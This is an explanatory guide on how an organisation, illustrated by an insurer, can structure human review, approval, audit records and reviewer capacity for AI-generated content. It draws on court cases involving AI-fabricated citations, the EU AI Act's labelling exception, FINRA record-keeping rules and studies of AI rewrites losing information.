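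The best argument against imperfect review is that it gives people false confidence. An employee who knows that a specialist will read an article may send it off unread. If this raised the share of articles with errors from 5% to 12.5%, specialists who caught 60% of those articles would miss 4.5 a week, as many as would go out if there were no review. Nothing suggests that the effect is normally so large, but the insurer can guard against it by having employees check their own drafts first and telling them what the specialists found.

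Review can also be unfair to the reviewer. Naito mentions researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system without real control over it. A specialist with too little time and no access to the sources is in that position. Their review would give the insurer someone to blame for a wrong deadline without making its customers any safer.

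The Reuters Institute advises keeping human oversight and designing systems that don't depend on people catching every error. The insurer's letter template does this for deadlines, which match the policy no matter how tired the specialist is.

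## Deciding who approves and what the approval covers

A letter may still contain an error after a careful review, so whoever approves it takes a risk on the insurer's behalf. The insurer should decide in advance who may take that risk for each tier, so that it doesn't fall to whoever is available when the draft is ready. It should also decide in advance which version of the letter the approval covers.

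### What an approver needs

Each of the insurer's tiers has one approving role, from the employee who will use an internal note up to the general counsel, who approves regulated and legal documents. Several specialists approve customer messages, but each message goes to only one of them. The rule names roles rather than individuals because people change jobs, and a list shows who currently holds each role.

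Approvers need to know the subject well enough to judge what the reviewer tells them, but they don't have to repeat the review. The head of communications, for example, can't recheck 20 claims in every article, but should be able to pick out the two that matter most and ask the specialist which documents support them.

Giving someone formal authority to refuse is easy, but if the head of communications has to defend every refusal to the sales director, the refusals will soon stop. The insurer can count how many items each approver has sent back. An approver who has refused nothing in a year may have received excellent drafts, but the insurer should find out whether they felt able to refuse.

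Approving the 90 public articles and marketing claims, at an illustrative five minutes each, would take the head of communications seven and a half hours a week, on top of the specialists' 30 hours of review. If the head of communications has only two hours free, each item gets 80 seconds. The insurer could then appoint a second approver for marketing claims, as long as one person still decides on each item.

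Each approver needs a deputy with the same power to refuse, to cover holidays and illness. The insurer should choose the deputy beforehand, because a colleague who steps in at short notice may not know they can refuse. Nobody should act as deputy for an item they wrote. If neither the approver nor the deputy is available, the item waits.

### Manager, specialist, central team or committee

Organisations usually choose the author's manager as the approver because this needs no new arrangements. Managers know the work and can insist on changes. But they share the author's deadline, and they tend to trust people whose earlier work was good, even if that work was written without AI.

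A specialist from another team has less reason to want the item out today and knows more about its subject, but may not know other relevant facts, such as whether the new claims process is ready. Specialists may also be too junior to stop a director's project unless the insurer explicitly gives them that power.

A central team can apply one standard across the organisation, but it knows less about each item, and everyone waits in the same queue. Like James Fletcher's team at the BBC, the insurer's team could advise people instead of approving everything. It could also write the rules and check a sample of items.

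Committees are useful for rare decisions that need several kinds of knowledge, such as whether to let an AI agent answer questions about insurance cover. They are a poor way to approve a single letter, because each member can assume that another has read it closely. If the insurer uses a committee, one member should make the decision after hearing the others.

### Cork v Smith

In a 2026 English High Court case, two supervisors with ample knowledge and authority approved a letter that quoted an invented rule. In the judgment, *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith*, Mullen (2026) reconstructs what happened from witness statements, messages between colleagues and 59 pages of a junior solicitor's chats with an AI program.

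The law firm Pinsent Masons had asked the court to transfer several insolvency cases because the practitioner in charge was changing firms. Its draft order would also have released that practitioner from liability. On 20 March the judge asked what power the court had to do this for liquidators. A junior solicitor, whom the judgment calls Lawyer A, put the question to an AI program the firm was piloting. The program produced a paragraph that gave the court this power and attributed it to rule 12.37(5) of the insolvency rules. The real rule 12.37(5) deals with who may apply.

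Lawyer A emailed the invented text to Samantha Poulton, a senior associate, without mentioning AI. Poulton had once looked for such a power and found none. She assumed Lawyer A had found something she had missed, and did not look up the rule.

Lawyer A then had the AI program draft a reply to the court. On 30 March it went through approval in under three hours:

- Shortly after noon, Lawyer A sent the draft to Poulton and to Steven Cottee, the partner in charge.
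- At 1.10pm Cottee replied that it looked "good to go". He had taken the quotation at face value.
- At 2.10pm Poulton said the letter was "fine". She had given it only a cursory review because Cottee had already checked it.
- At 2.27pm Lawyer A asked the AI program for the exact wording of the rule. It repeated the invented text, with a warning to verify it on the government's legislation website.
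- At 2.42pm the program's last answer again recommended checking the website, or else removing the quotation marks and presenting the text as a paraphrase.
- At 2.51pm Lawyer A sent the letter to the court. The quotation marks were gone, but the words "which provides as follows" still introduced the text.

Cottee and Poulton did not know that Lawyer A had used AI for the letter. Poulton also relied on Cottee's check, so the second approval added very little to the first.

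The judge looked up the rule, searched for the quoted words elsewhere and asked the firm where they came from. Lawyer A went back to the AI program and pasted in the real rule. The program's answer was that the quoted wording did not exist and that the firm should frankly admit it. Lawyer A instead asked for an explanation of why the firm had cited the rule.

Poulton asked Lawyer A where the text had come from and whether it was a summary. Lawyer A said it was, and Poulton replied that the letter should explain that it was a summary "drawn from X Y and Z". Lawyer A pasted her message into the AI program, which filled in X, Y and Z.

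In its second letter, dated 14 April, the firm therefore told the court that the text was a summary of several provisions and had never been intended as a quotation. Poulton checked the provisions, was "confused" about why the letter referred to one of them, and approved the letter anyway. Checking the provisions could not have confirmed the letter's main claim, which was about how the firm had produced the first letter. To confirm that, she needed to ask Lawyer A what they had done.

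The first letter, which answered a routine question, had two approvals. Only Poulton approved the second, which had to explain to a judge why the firm had quoted a rule that did not exist. An organisation that has to explain an error should send the explanation to a more senior approver who had no part in the error.

Mullen concluded that both letters were misleading. The judge accepted that Poulton and Cottee had not meant to mislead anyone, but said that both should have checked the text and appeared not to have supervised Lawyer A adequately. The judge called Lawyer A's conduct "very troubling" and considered contempt proceedings, but decided they would be disproportionate. The firm had already reported itself to the Solicitors Regulation Authority, and the judge left the investigation to the regulator. The published judgment served as a public admonishment of the firm, Poulton and Cottee.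 These are not final findings of fact, because nobody cross-examined the witnesses and Lawyer A gave no statement. If the firm had given the true reason at once and apologised, the judge might have taken no action beyond making sure that its clients did not bear the cost.

### What an approver should ask

Pinsent Masons already had a policy under which a qualified person had to check AI-assisted work "in the usual way". But the usual way relies on an old assumption that a solicitor who quotes a rule has read it. The judge wanted junior lawyers to tell their supervisors whether they had used AI and whether they had checked its output, and supervisors can also ask them.

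In an American case, lawyers from two firms worked on a brief that began as an outline one of them, Copeland, had generated with AI. His colleagues did not know he had used AI, "nor did they ask him", ABA Journal reports. About nine of the brief's 27 legal citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the authorities did not exist. When a court-appointed official pointed out two errors, the lawyers removed those two and refiled the brief with other AI-generated errors still in it. As at Pinsent Masons, someone should have rechecked the whole document after the first warning.

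The insurer's approvers could ask every author, "Did AI produce any of this, and what did you open to check it?" Some may lie, but lying in answer to a direct question is harder than leaving something out.

Approval works better still when the approver can see the source. Langham (2026) describes a law firm that filed a document with AI errors and then began requiring a PDF of the court's decision for every quotation. The responsible lawyer has to download and read each PDF. If Lawyer A had needed to attach rule 12.37, Cottee could have seen within a minute that it did not contain the quoted words.

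### When the document arrives at the last minute

Lawyers from outside an American court's area often have to work with *local counsel*, a lawyer admitted there who signs or files documents that others wrote. Local counsel are therefore in much the same position as an approver.

In the Delaware case over AI-invented authorities, decided in November 2026, the judge sanctioned two lawyers but not the third, who was local counsel. Law360 reports that the judge still found that local counsel had broken the rules of professional conduct, although the lawyer said he had received the brief at the last minute.

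Other courts have distinguished between breaking a rule and deserving a penalty. In February the US District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) found that all five lawyers who signed filings with fabricated authorities had violated the federal rule on signing court papers. It released one from further sanctions and penalised the other four in proportion to their roles.

In a Pennsylvania case, a local lawyer and a New York colleague signed a motion with at least eight faulty citations. The local lawyer had joined the case on 21 October 2025, and the response to the complaint was due on 4 November, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026) reports that one lawyer had to pay $4,000 to a non-profit legal service, while the other had to share his firm's new AI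 policy with a lawyers' group. The penalties differed because the lawyers had responded differently to the errors, according to eDiscovery Today's *Case Citation Hallucinations Lead to Different Sanctions for Each Lawyer* (2026).

Some local counsel have received heavier penalties. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes a case in which one had to pay over $14,000 for failing to "meaningfully participate", despite an earlier warning. In another, described in *Nonexistent case citations on both sides rubberstamping by local counsel*, the court removed the local lawyers from the case, fined them $1,000 each and referred them to the bar authorities. It called the case a prime example of the risk of serving as a "rubberstamp".

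These duties bind lawyers, not an insurer's head of communications, but an approver in any organisation can have to choose between signing something unread and missing a deadline. The insurer can make this rarer by setting a cut-off. Since a legal document takes two hours to review, the general counsel might refuse any that arrives after noon on the day before it is due. If one arrives late, the insurer can ask for an extension or send a shorter document containing only what somebody has checked.

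### What counts as review under EU law

Under Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act, an organisation must label AI-generated text it publishes on matters of public interest unless the text has undergone human review or editorial control and someone also holds editorial responsibility for it.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain these conditions in paragraphs 133 to 138. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They define human review as "the deliberate examination of the substance of the content" by people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement, and this must include at least fact-checking. Editorial control means that a responsible editor or similar body has the power to approve, alter or reject the text on substantive grounds,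 and actually uses it.

| What happens before publication | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| A specialist examines the substance and checks the facts. | Yes, as human review |
| An editor with the power to reject the text judges its substance. | Yes, as editorial control |
| Someone corrects the spelling and grammar. | No |
| A second AI system edits the text and a person skims the grammar. | No |
| The organisation has an editorial policy, but nobody examines this text. | No |
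| An approver signs without engaging with the substance. | No |

Editorial responsibility covers the review itself, and an individual, a company or an editorial board can hold it. The European Commission wants the holder's identity and contact details to be easy to find, for example in a website's terms and conditions. If an insurer holds editorial responsibility, its head of communications would not take it over by approving an article.

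The rule applies to the insurer only if it publishes for readers in the EU, and then only to some of its content. Ordinary advertisements and product descriptions aren't covered unless they make claims about matters such as health, consumer safety or sustainability. The rule does cover investor reports on a listed company's website, and it would cover the insurer's warning about faulty boilers. But if a specialist checked the facts and the head of communications approved the text, the insurer could publish the warning without a label.

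The exception covers text, not deepfakes. If the boiler warning included a realistic AI-generated video of an explosion in a real street, the insurer would have to label the video even if people had approved it. Works that are evidently artistic or satirical may use a less intrusive disclosure.

Under paragraph 136, any substantive AI intervention after the review also voids the exception. If an employee asks an AI system to make the approved boiler warning friendlier and publishes the result, the insurer has to label it or have somebody review it again.

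### Doubts about the exception

It may be hard to say when a review is too superficial to count, because the guidelines set no minimum time. Ninety seconds could be enough for a two-sentence storm warning but far too short for an annual report. Paragraph 136 is also unclear about small changes. One sentence covers any AI system that modifies, supplements or reformulates approved text, while the next withdraws the exception only for "substantive" interventions. An organisation and a regulator could reasonably disagree about whether shortening a sentence is substantive.

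Organisations have a motive to call a quick skim a review and omit the AI label, since readers tend to trust labelled text less. Even a genuine review may miss most of the errors, as the physicians' did. Readers can therefore infer very little about a text's accuracy from the absence of a label.

The people who answer for a text may also lack real control over it. For *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom*, Yu, Chi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 media professionals in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. One journalist said, "With my pay and resources I can only verify so far." Another participant held management responsible unless employees had ignored approval procedures, reasoning that no organisation could employ thousands of people to double-check its AI-generated texts. Some staff use their own AI tools when the official ones don't meet their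 needs, so that exception could put much of the blame back on individuals.

The exception still has some value despite these doubts. It excludes the empty approvals that are easiest to abuse, and organisations with sound editorial processes can rely on those processes. They can also follow a code of practice, which specifies what to document. An organisation unsure whether its review was good enough can label the text.

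### Tying approval to one version

After Cottee and Poulton approved a letter to the court, Lawyer A made a small edit, removing the quotation marks, because the AI program could not verify the rule on which the whole letter depended. Mullen thought that the letter would probably not have gone out in that form if the supervisors had known this. Anyone who changes an approved item should therefore tell the approver what they changed and why.

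With AI, people can make much larger changes to approved content in seconds. Yu and colleagues tested what happens to information when AI adapts a finished article. They had four AI models rewrite each of 12 published news articles from Germany, Australia and China for five audiences, including young people, radio listeners over 65 and language learners. Half of the prompts asked only for an adaptation, while the other half also told the model to change only the form and keep the facts, the certainty of statements and the balance between positions. This produced 480 versions.

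A researcher had identified two to four pieces of essential information in each article, 31 in all, and checked the choices with a journalist. These included central claims, qualifications and context. The researchers then used software to determine which pieces each version kept. Its results matched human judgements in 91% of the 103 cases they checked.

On average, the versions kept only 71% to 80% of the essential information, depending on the model, although none of the omissions changed an article's main idea. Telling the model to preserve the meaning raised that share by three to nine percentage points, but the best model still lost about 17%. One German article described a plan to turn vacant buildings into affordable housing. One model's version for young readers left out that safety requirements would still apply, while its version for language learners included this.

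The models had to fit each English or German version into 120 to 180 words. Human editors working to the same length would probably have lost some information too, but the study did not test this. Another researcher might also have chosen different facts as essential. Still, an editor who approved the original article could not assume that every version included the most important facts.

The same could happen to the water-damage letter. Suppose it contains three facts that customers need, and each independently has an 80% chance of surviving an AI rewrite. A rewritten letter would keep all three only 51% of the time. If the insurer made five versions for different groups of customers, the chance that every version kept all three would be under 4%. An approver who read only the original would not notice the missing facts, because nothing in the original is wrong.

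Letting AI change an approved item's form but not its meaning is a hard rule to keep to, because small changes in wording can alter the meaning. Many of the journalists whom Yu and colleagues interviewed draw this line, but one pointed out that saying shopkeepers "could open" their shops again, instead of "opened" them, suggests that something had been stopping them. In an insurance letter, changing "we will pay" to "we may pay" would do far more damage.

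The insurer can build this into its software, so that the mailing system accepts only the exact text that the head of communications approved and any edit needs a new approval. The software can show the approver the old and new versions side by side with the changes marked, so that a corrected typo takes a few seconds to approve. For a shortened letter, the approver should also have a list of facts it must still include, such as the 60-day deadline, because omissions are easy to overlook in a smooth rewrite.

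This won't work if AI writes a different version for every reader. One newsroom manager in the study doubted that journalists could read a thousand versions in full. Yu and colleagues recommend linking each version to a reviewed original and checking that the essential information is still there. The insurer could have software check every version and a person check a sample. In the EU, however, automated review does not count as human review, and approving the original does not cover text that AI rewrites afterwards. If the insurer publishes its boiler warning this way, it should label every version that no person has reviewed.

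## Keeping a record that shows what was reviewed

The insurer's software can block the publication of any text that the head of communications has not approved. But if a customer disputes the burst-pipe article a year later, the insurer also has to show what the specialist checked before that approval. By then the specialist will have reviewed hundreds of other articles and is unlikely to remember what they checked in this one.

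### Six questions for an outsider

Someone who had nothing to do with the article should be able to answer these questions from the audit trail alone:

- Which version did the insurer release?
- What produced it?
- Which sources does it rely on?
- Who checked what?
- Who approved this version, and when?
- What changed afterwards?

Here is a sample record for the article, which belongs to tier 3. The details are illustrative, and a real record would name the people.

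| Question | Record |
|---|---|
| Version released | Version 4, on the website from 12 November at 9am. Saved copy of the whole page, with headline, picture and caption. File code matches the approved version. |
| What produced it | A claims employee and the company's drafting tool. Model version, prompt and first AI draft saved. |
| Sources | Claims database, search of 3 November. Policy wording, section on reporting leaks. Email from the chair of the plumbers' association. |
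| Checks | Claims specialist, 10 November, 2.05pm to 2.25pm. Changed 35% to 30%. Found no duplicate claims. Deleted the finding on pipe insulation because the study covers only plumbers' impressions. Chair confirmed the quotation. |
| Approval | Head of communications refused version 3 on 11 November because the caption implied that the picture showed a real customer's home. Approved version 4 at 4.20pm. |
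| Later changes | 2 December: new phone number for claims. Specialist checked version 5 and head of communications approved it the same day. |

The file code is a *hash*, a short string that software calculates from a file. Changing a single character of the article changes the hash, so an investigator can confirm in seconds whether the published version matches the approved one.

The insurer has to save the AI draft itself because running the same prompt again may produce different text. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes an advisory chatbot whose operator did not log the setting that controls how much its answers vary. Two people could ask the same question and get contradictory advice, and the records would not show why.

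A tier 1 note needs far less:

> Notes of the claims team's meeting, 12 November. Employee's name. Company drafting tool. Version saved at 10.14am.

The software can record all of this automatically. If someone later pastes the note into an email to a customer, the email needs its own tier 2 record.

### Why a ticked box is weak evidence

If the publishing software requires a specialist to tick a box marked "Facts checked" before continuing, the tick shows that someone using the specialist's account clicked at a certain time. It doesn't show which sources, if any, the specialist read.

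An approval email can also fail to show what was reviewed. The partner's "good to go" in *Cork v Smith* recorded a name and a time, but no check of the rule. The junior solicitor's chats with the AI program were much more informative.

FINRA's *3110. Supervision* already requires US brokerage firms to record, for each message they review, the reviewer, the message, the date and what the firm did about any significant regulatory issue. It also states that "merely opening a communication is not sufficient review".

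| Trace | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Ticked box | Someone used the account at that time. | The person may have read nothing. |
| Time the article was open | The reviewer had time to read it. | The reviewer may have been at lunch. |
| Source opened | The reviewer could compare it with the article. | The reviewer may not have reached the relevant page. |
| Supporting passage saved for each claim | Someone found the evidence. | An AI tool may have chosen the passage. |
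| Factual correction | The reviewer compared that fact with something. | A correct article produces no corrections. |
| Reason for a refusal | The approver considered the substance. | The approver may have looked at nothing else. |

For routine work, a saved passage from the source is probably the most useful record of review, because an outsider can check whether it appears in the source and supports the claim. Corrections are good evidence of review only if they concern facts, because invented quotations can survive thousands of other edits, as they did in Rosenbaum's book.

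Reviewers who know that the software logs which sources they open may open them just for the log. The insurer can't fully prevent this, but the errors it plants to measure detection rates would help expose it, because a specialist who opens every source and still misses most of the wrong numbers is not reading the sources carefully.

### What the EU's code asks organisations to document

*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, June 2026) sets out what signatories should document if they use the EU's labelling exception for reviewed text. The European Commission describes the code as a voluntary way to demonstrate compliance.

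The relevant part is Commitment 4 in the section on labelling. Media organisations that already follow editorial standards and are subject to media regulation or self-regulation can rely on their existing procedures. Every other signatory, such as an insurer, needs a policy for human review or editorial control before publication. The policy has to suit the organisation's size and resources and include at least:

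- the name, role and contact details of the person or organisation with editorial responsibility
- an overview of the procedures and staff that ensure review takes place and someone assumes editorial responsibility before publication

Signatories must also publish contact details for whoever holds editorial responsibility, unless these are already public. They may record how they reviewed a text or used AI in it, but they don't have to. Under the code, the overview does not entail documenting "individual instances of human review or editorial control".

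This keeps the burden low for a small charity that publishes a few articles a month, and a regulator would gain little from thousands of forms marked "reviewed". But it leaves a signatory poorly prepared for a dispute about a single text. Suppose a researcher complains that the insurer's boiler warning is AI-generated and has no label. The code elsewhere requires signatories to investigate well-supported complaints about labels and fix any breach without undue delay. The insurer's policy would show that a specialist normally reviews such warnings, but not that anyone reviewed this one, which the exception requires.

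The insurer should therefore keep a record for each item in tiers 3 and 4, even though the code doesn't require it. Without a record of a review, the insurer can add a label, but it can't show that it was entitled to publish the text unlabelled.

### Records that financial firms must keep

Brokerage firms in the US have stricter duties. FINRA requires them to keep a copy of each retail communication, along with the dates of first and last use, the name of any principal who approved it and the date of approval. If no principal approved it in advance, the firm must record who prepared or distributed it. The firm must also record the source of any statistical table, chart or other illustration. According to Vigilant's *10 THINGS EVERY BROKER-DEALER NEEDS TO KNOW ABOUT FINRA RULE 2210*, firms must keep these records for at least three years, and in an easily accessible place for the first two.

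A firm could meet all these requirements without recording what the principal checked. The sourcing requirement covers charts but not numbers in the text, although an AI system can get either wrong. The insurer's tier 3 record goes further on both points.

Neither FINRA nor the US Securities and Exchange Commission has set retention rules specifically for AI, according to a panel of lawyers, compliance executives and technology providers reported in PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026). The panellists said existing duties generally apply whether a person or an AI system did the work. FINRA's *Communications with the Public*, part of its 2026 oversight report, accordingly advises firms to supervise AI chatbots' messages to investors and retain the chat sessions.

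Existing record-keeping rules don't always fit AI tools. For ordinary correspondence, FINRA requires that a firm's records make it possible to identify the people who prepared and reviewed each message. If an AI agent writes and sends a reply by itself, it is not obvious whom the firm should name. It could name the person responsible for the agent, but that person may never have seen the message. FINRA's 2027 oversight report, as Almazora quotes it, warns that "limited auditability" may compound the risks of agents that work with little or no human validation.

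Firms also disagree about whether they have to keep prompts. Debevoise lists prompt and output logs and the model version among the things FINRA's 2026 report suggests monitoring. Some commentators took the report to mean that firms must now keep a record of every prompt. Archive Intel's *What FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Means for AI and Recordkeeping* points out that FINRA wrote only that monitoring "may include" such logs. Archive Intel sells archiving software, so it has little reason to understate what firms must keep.

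It is more concerned about the notes that AI assistants write after client meetings. A firm's archive captures emails automatically, but if an adviser signed up for the meeting assistant on a phone, its notes may never reach the archive. Global Relay's *FINRA 2026 Oversight Report flags GenAI, recordkeeping, and cybersecurity risks* says that FINRA has fined several firms and individuals for missing records, often of messages sent outside official channels.

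### How much of the drafting to keep

Since 1 January 2026, police departments in California have had to disclose on every page of a report if an officer used AI to draft it. They must also preserve the original AI draft and the body camera footage or audio used to produce it, according to Police1. ETO, which summarises AI legislation, adds that departments must keep the first draft for as long as the official report, and that an officer must sign to verify the report's accuracy.

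The California Public Defenders Association sponsored the law. Its director, Kate Chatfield, argued in a California State Senate press release that police accounts often become "the default truth" even when they contain errors. A defence lawyer who has the first draft can see whether the officer corrected the AI system's account or signed it unchanged.

An earlier version of the California bill would have required the software to keep every change and identify who made it. Later amendments narrowed this audit trail, according to an analysis for the Legislature. Comparing the first draft with the final report still shows what changed, but not who changed it or in what order. This may matter little when one officer writes and signs the report, but three people handle an insurer's article, so it is worth recording who made each change.

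*Inspectable AI for Science* (Binkyte, Abuaddba and colleagues, 2026) proposes packaging a scientific paper with a record of how its authors used AI. The package contains the model's settings, the prompt template, interaction logs, the authors' notes, the AI draft and a trace of the edits people made to it. A one-page "inspection card" summarises the rest.

They demonstrated the format by having a small AI model draft a literature review from notes they had written after reading the papers. They told the model to use only those papers and mark any unsupported claim for a human to check. The sample card lists the model, its settings and a hash of the notes. It also states that "All interpretations, claims, and references were verified by the authors", which is no better evidence of a review than a ticked box. The edit trace is better evidence because it shows what the authors changed.

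The proposal has only one demonstration, which covers one stage of writing a paper. Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether reviewers find the records useful. They also point out that people often work with AI in scattered, exploratory conversations, which are much harder to package than a single planned run. An employee who tries three tools in one morning would have the same difficulty with the insurer's form.

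### The costs of keeping everything

Staff time for record-keeping costs the insurer far more than storage. If each item and its drafts took up one megabyte, 1,000 items a week would come to 52 gigabytes a year, which fits on a phone, though video would take more. Writing a record by hand might take five minutes, or seven and a half hours a week for the 90 tier 3 items. Doing this for all 1,000 items would take 83 hours, nearly as long as the 100 hours of review. In the lower tiers, the insurer can afford only records that software creates automatically.

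Prompts can contain private information. An insurer's employee who asks an AI system to summarise a claim may paste in a customer's medical history, and a complete log would then hold a second copy of it. Binkyte and colleagues suggest replacing sensitive text in the widely shared record with its hash. If the insurer keeps the original in a restricted store, an authorised auditor can later use the hash to confirm that nobody altered it. But once the insurer deletes the original, nobody can recover it from the hash.

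Opponents in a lawsuit may be able to demand the logs as well. A prompt such as "make this exclusion sound less alarming" would look bad in court, even if the employee rejected the result. Some lawyers will therefore advise keeping as little as possible, but the insurer would then lose the evidence that the specialist checked the letter. A reasonable compromise is to delete routine prompts on a fixed schedule, keep the review and approval records for as long as someone could bring a claim over the item, and suspend deletion as soon as a dispute seems likely.

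Logging can also drive people away from official tools. Binkyte and colleagues note that researchers who disclose AI assistance may seem less competent, which encourages them to under-report it, and that bans lead people to hide their AI use. Employees have a similar reason to use a private chatbot if their manager reads their prompts. The insurer could restrict the logs to people investigating an incident or testing the records, and promise not to use prompts in performance reviews. It would probably learn more about how employees produce its content, even though it would collect less information about each of them.

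### Watermarks and signed metadata

Some AI-generated files carry a record of how they were made. Under the EU's code, companies that provide generative AI systems should mark most output in two ways. The first is *signed metadata*, a statement attached to the file that AI generated or altered the content, with a digital signature that exposes tampering. The second is an *imperceptible watermark*, a hidden pattern in the content itself that software can detect. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark, and very short text needs neither. Bontcheva and colleagues accept that a watermark may be less reliable in a text of a few hundred words than in a very long document.

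Such marks help identify what produced an item, especially if it came from an advertising agency that kept poor records, but they are not evidence that anyone reviewed or approved it. The water-damage letter could carry the same watermark whether it gave customers 30 days or 60, and whether the head of communications approved or refused it. A company could add an approver's signature to a file's metadata, but that would be a separate system, and the signature would still show only that someone signed.

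The difference matters in an audit that Paul and Nandy describe of an AI system that produced 3,500 marketing items a day. Experts found four problems in a manual audit, and automated checks found the same four:

- The items had no machine-readable marking.
- Descriptions of beauty products varied with the customer's implied demographic group, in how positive their adjectives were and how many benefits they claimed.
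- The company had trained the system on 18 months of old marketing copy without recording which customer groups or product categories were overrepresented.
- The safety filter blocked 99.2% of overtly harmful output but let through 34% of 150 test items that were technically true but misleading.

All four are worth fixing, and the last could mislead a great many customers. But none concerns who reviewed or approved the items, so the company could fix them all and still be unable to tell whether anyone had looked at a particular advertisement before customers saw it.

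Paul and Nandy studied only this system and the advisory chatbot, and they counted failures according to their own reading of the EU's AI Act. They warn that passing the automated checks shows only that a system meets the criteria someone has programmed. Their criteria for logs include protection against tampering and a link between each entry and the request that produced it. An insurer could usefully copy these, but it would also have to record the names of the reviewer and approver and what each of them did.

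### Reconstructing ten items

The insurer can test its audit trail by picking ten released items and asking someone who was not involved to reconstruct how each was made, checked and approved. It should pick them from the places where content leaves the company rather than from the approval records, which would omit any item that bypassed approval.

A random sample of ten items would contain about six internal notes and have only a one-in-ten chance of including any legal document. It is more useful to pick, say, one item from tier 1 and three from each of the other tiers. At least one should be an item corrected after release, because organisations often lose track of later versions.

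The investigator has 30 minutes per item to try to answer the six questions without asking anyone who worked on it. For a tier 3 or tier 4 item, the investigator also opens two of the sources to check whether they contain the saved passages. A tier 1 note passes if the record shows who made it, with which tool and when.

Suppose the investigator can identify the released version and its approver for all nine items in the higher tiers, but can tell what the reviewer checked in only four cases. The insurer's approval records are in good order, but it should change what its reviewers save. If instead two items have no record at all, the insurer should look for a way that content is being released without going through the approval software.

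A random sample of ten items will probably expose a common problem but could easily miss a rare one. If a fifth of all items had incomplete records, the sample would have an 89% chance of including at least one of them. If one item in twenty had incomplete records, the chance would be 40%. The insurer could repeat the test with new items every three months, and right after it introduces a new AI tool.

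Afterwards, the investigator asks the people involved to fill the gaps. They may well remember that the specialist phoned the plumbers' association or that a lawyer objected to a sentence. If such a detail was needed to answer one of the six questions, the insurer should add a place for it in the record.

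## Keeping release within the pace of review

The insurer's records show when each review began and ended, so a manager can compare the total time reviewers spend with the time they have. Reviewing all 1,000 items a week at the depth their tiers require takes 6,000 minutes. Suppose the insurer has three reviewers who can each give 20 hours a week, or 3,600 minutes in all. (The insurer's figures are again illustrative.) Even if employees keep reading their own internal notes, the other three tiers still need 4,800 minutes.

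### When review load exceeds capacity

Naito expresses the condition that the insurer fails to meet as an inequality:

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*

*V* is the number of items that need review in a period, and *L* is the reviewer time each item needs at the required depth. The review load is *V* × *L*. The review capacity, *C*, is the reviewer time available at that depth. Fatigue can reduce it, so an hour worked at the end of a long day may add less than an hour to *C*.

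If the load exceeds the capacity, reviewers have to skip some items or read them less thoroughly, unless the insurer makes items wait. If items wait, the queue would grow by 2,400 minutes of review work a week. After four weeks, a new item would wait more than two and a half weeks for a reviewer, which is too long for a customer with a flooded kitchen. Managers soon notice skipped items and long queues, but hurried reading is harder to see, so reviewers in an overloaded office will probably start to hurry.

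A more accurate AI system may not solve the problem. Naito gives the example of an agency that receives three times as many applications because of AI, while better screening halves its error rate. The agency would still approve 50% more harmful applications.

Nobody can do 6,000 minutes of work in 3,600, but Naito calls the model's inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis because it includes no measurements of how much work reviewers can handle before they miss more errors. The insurer's figure of 20 minutes per article is also a guess. Naito recommends plotting workload against error rates and keeping workload below the point where errors start to rise. The insurer could use the errors it plants to measure those rates.

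The model is meant for patent offices, courts, scientific journals and other bodies that accept submissions from outsiders and can't easily control how many arrive. For example, the preprint server arXiv began in 2026 to limit each person to two submissions a month. The insurer is in an easier position because its employees produce most of its items, and their managers can ask them to produce fewer.

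### Dividing up 3,600 minutes

Reviewing everything in tiers 3 and 4 takes 3,000 minutes. In the remaining 600 minutes, the reviewers can check 80 of the 300 customer messages and 60 of the 600 internal notes. The other 220 customer messages go out after only a software check of dates and amounts.

This breaks the insurer's rule that a specialist reads every customer message. The insurer should change the rule openly, with the general counsel's agreement. If it leaves the rule in place, the reviewers will have to break it, and each unread message will be a governance failure.

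Software should choose the samples at random once the drafts are finished. Employees who knew in advance which messages a specialist would read might take more care over those, and a busy specialist who chose the samples might pick the short ones.

### What a clean sample proves

If a reviewer checks 60 random internal notes and finds nothing wrong, this could be luck. A sample of 60 would be clean about 9% of the time if 4% of all notes contained an error, and slightly less than 5% of the time if 5% did. The insurer can therefore be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 5%, which could still mean nearly 30 wrong notes a week.

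If a share *p* of items contain an error, the chance that *n* random items are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a sample of *n* items has no errors, the highest plausible error rate, at 95% confidence, is roughly 3 divided by *n*. To show that the rate is under 1%, the insurer needs to check about 300 random notes and find no errors.

Checking 300 notes would take all 600 minutes of the week's sampling time. The insurer could instead combine five weekly samples of 60, as long as nothing important changes during those five weeks. If the supplier updates the AI system in the third week, the earlier notes are poor evidence about the new version.

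The calculation also assumes that reviewers find every error in the notes they read. If they find only 60%, an error rate of up to about 8% is still plausible after a clean sample of 60, and the insurer needs about 500 clean notes to show that the rate is under 1%.

Like the test of ten records, a sample of messages can easily miss a rare fault. A specialist who reads 80 of the 300 customer messages has a 27% chance of seeing a single wrong one, but a 96% chance of seeing at least one of ten spoiled by a faulty prompt. By the time the specialist sees one, the other spoiled messages may already have gone out. The insurer could hold each day's messages until a specialist has spent about an hour and a half checking that day's sample, and stop the whole batch if the specialist finds a serious error.

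### The effect of growth

The insurer's plan works only while the load stays the same. If the number of items in every tier grows by 5% a month, reviewing tiers 3 and 4 soon takes up the time meant for samples.

| Month | Minutes a week for tiers 3 and 4 | Minutes left for samples |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 3,000 | 600 |
| 1 | 3,150 | 450 |
| 2 | 3,308 | 292 |
| 3 | 3,473 | 127 |
| 4 | 3,647 | None |

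In the fourth month, reviewers can no longer finish even the two highest tiers.

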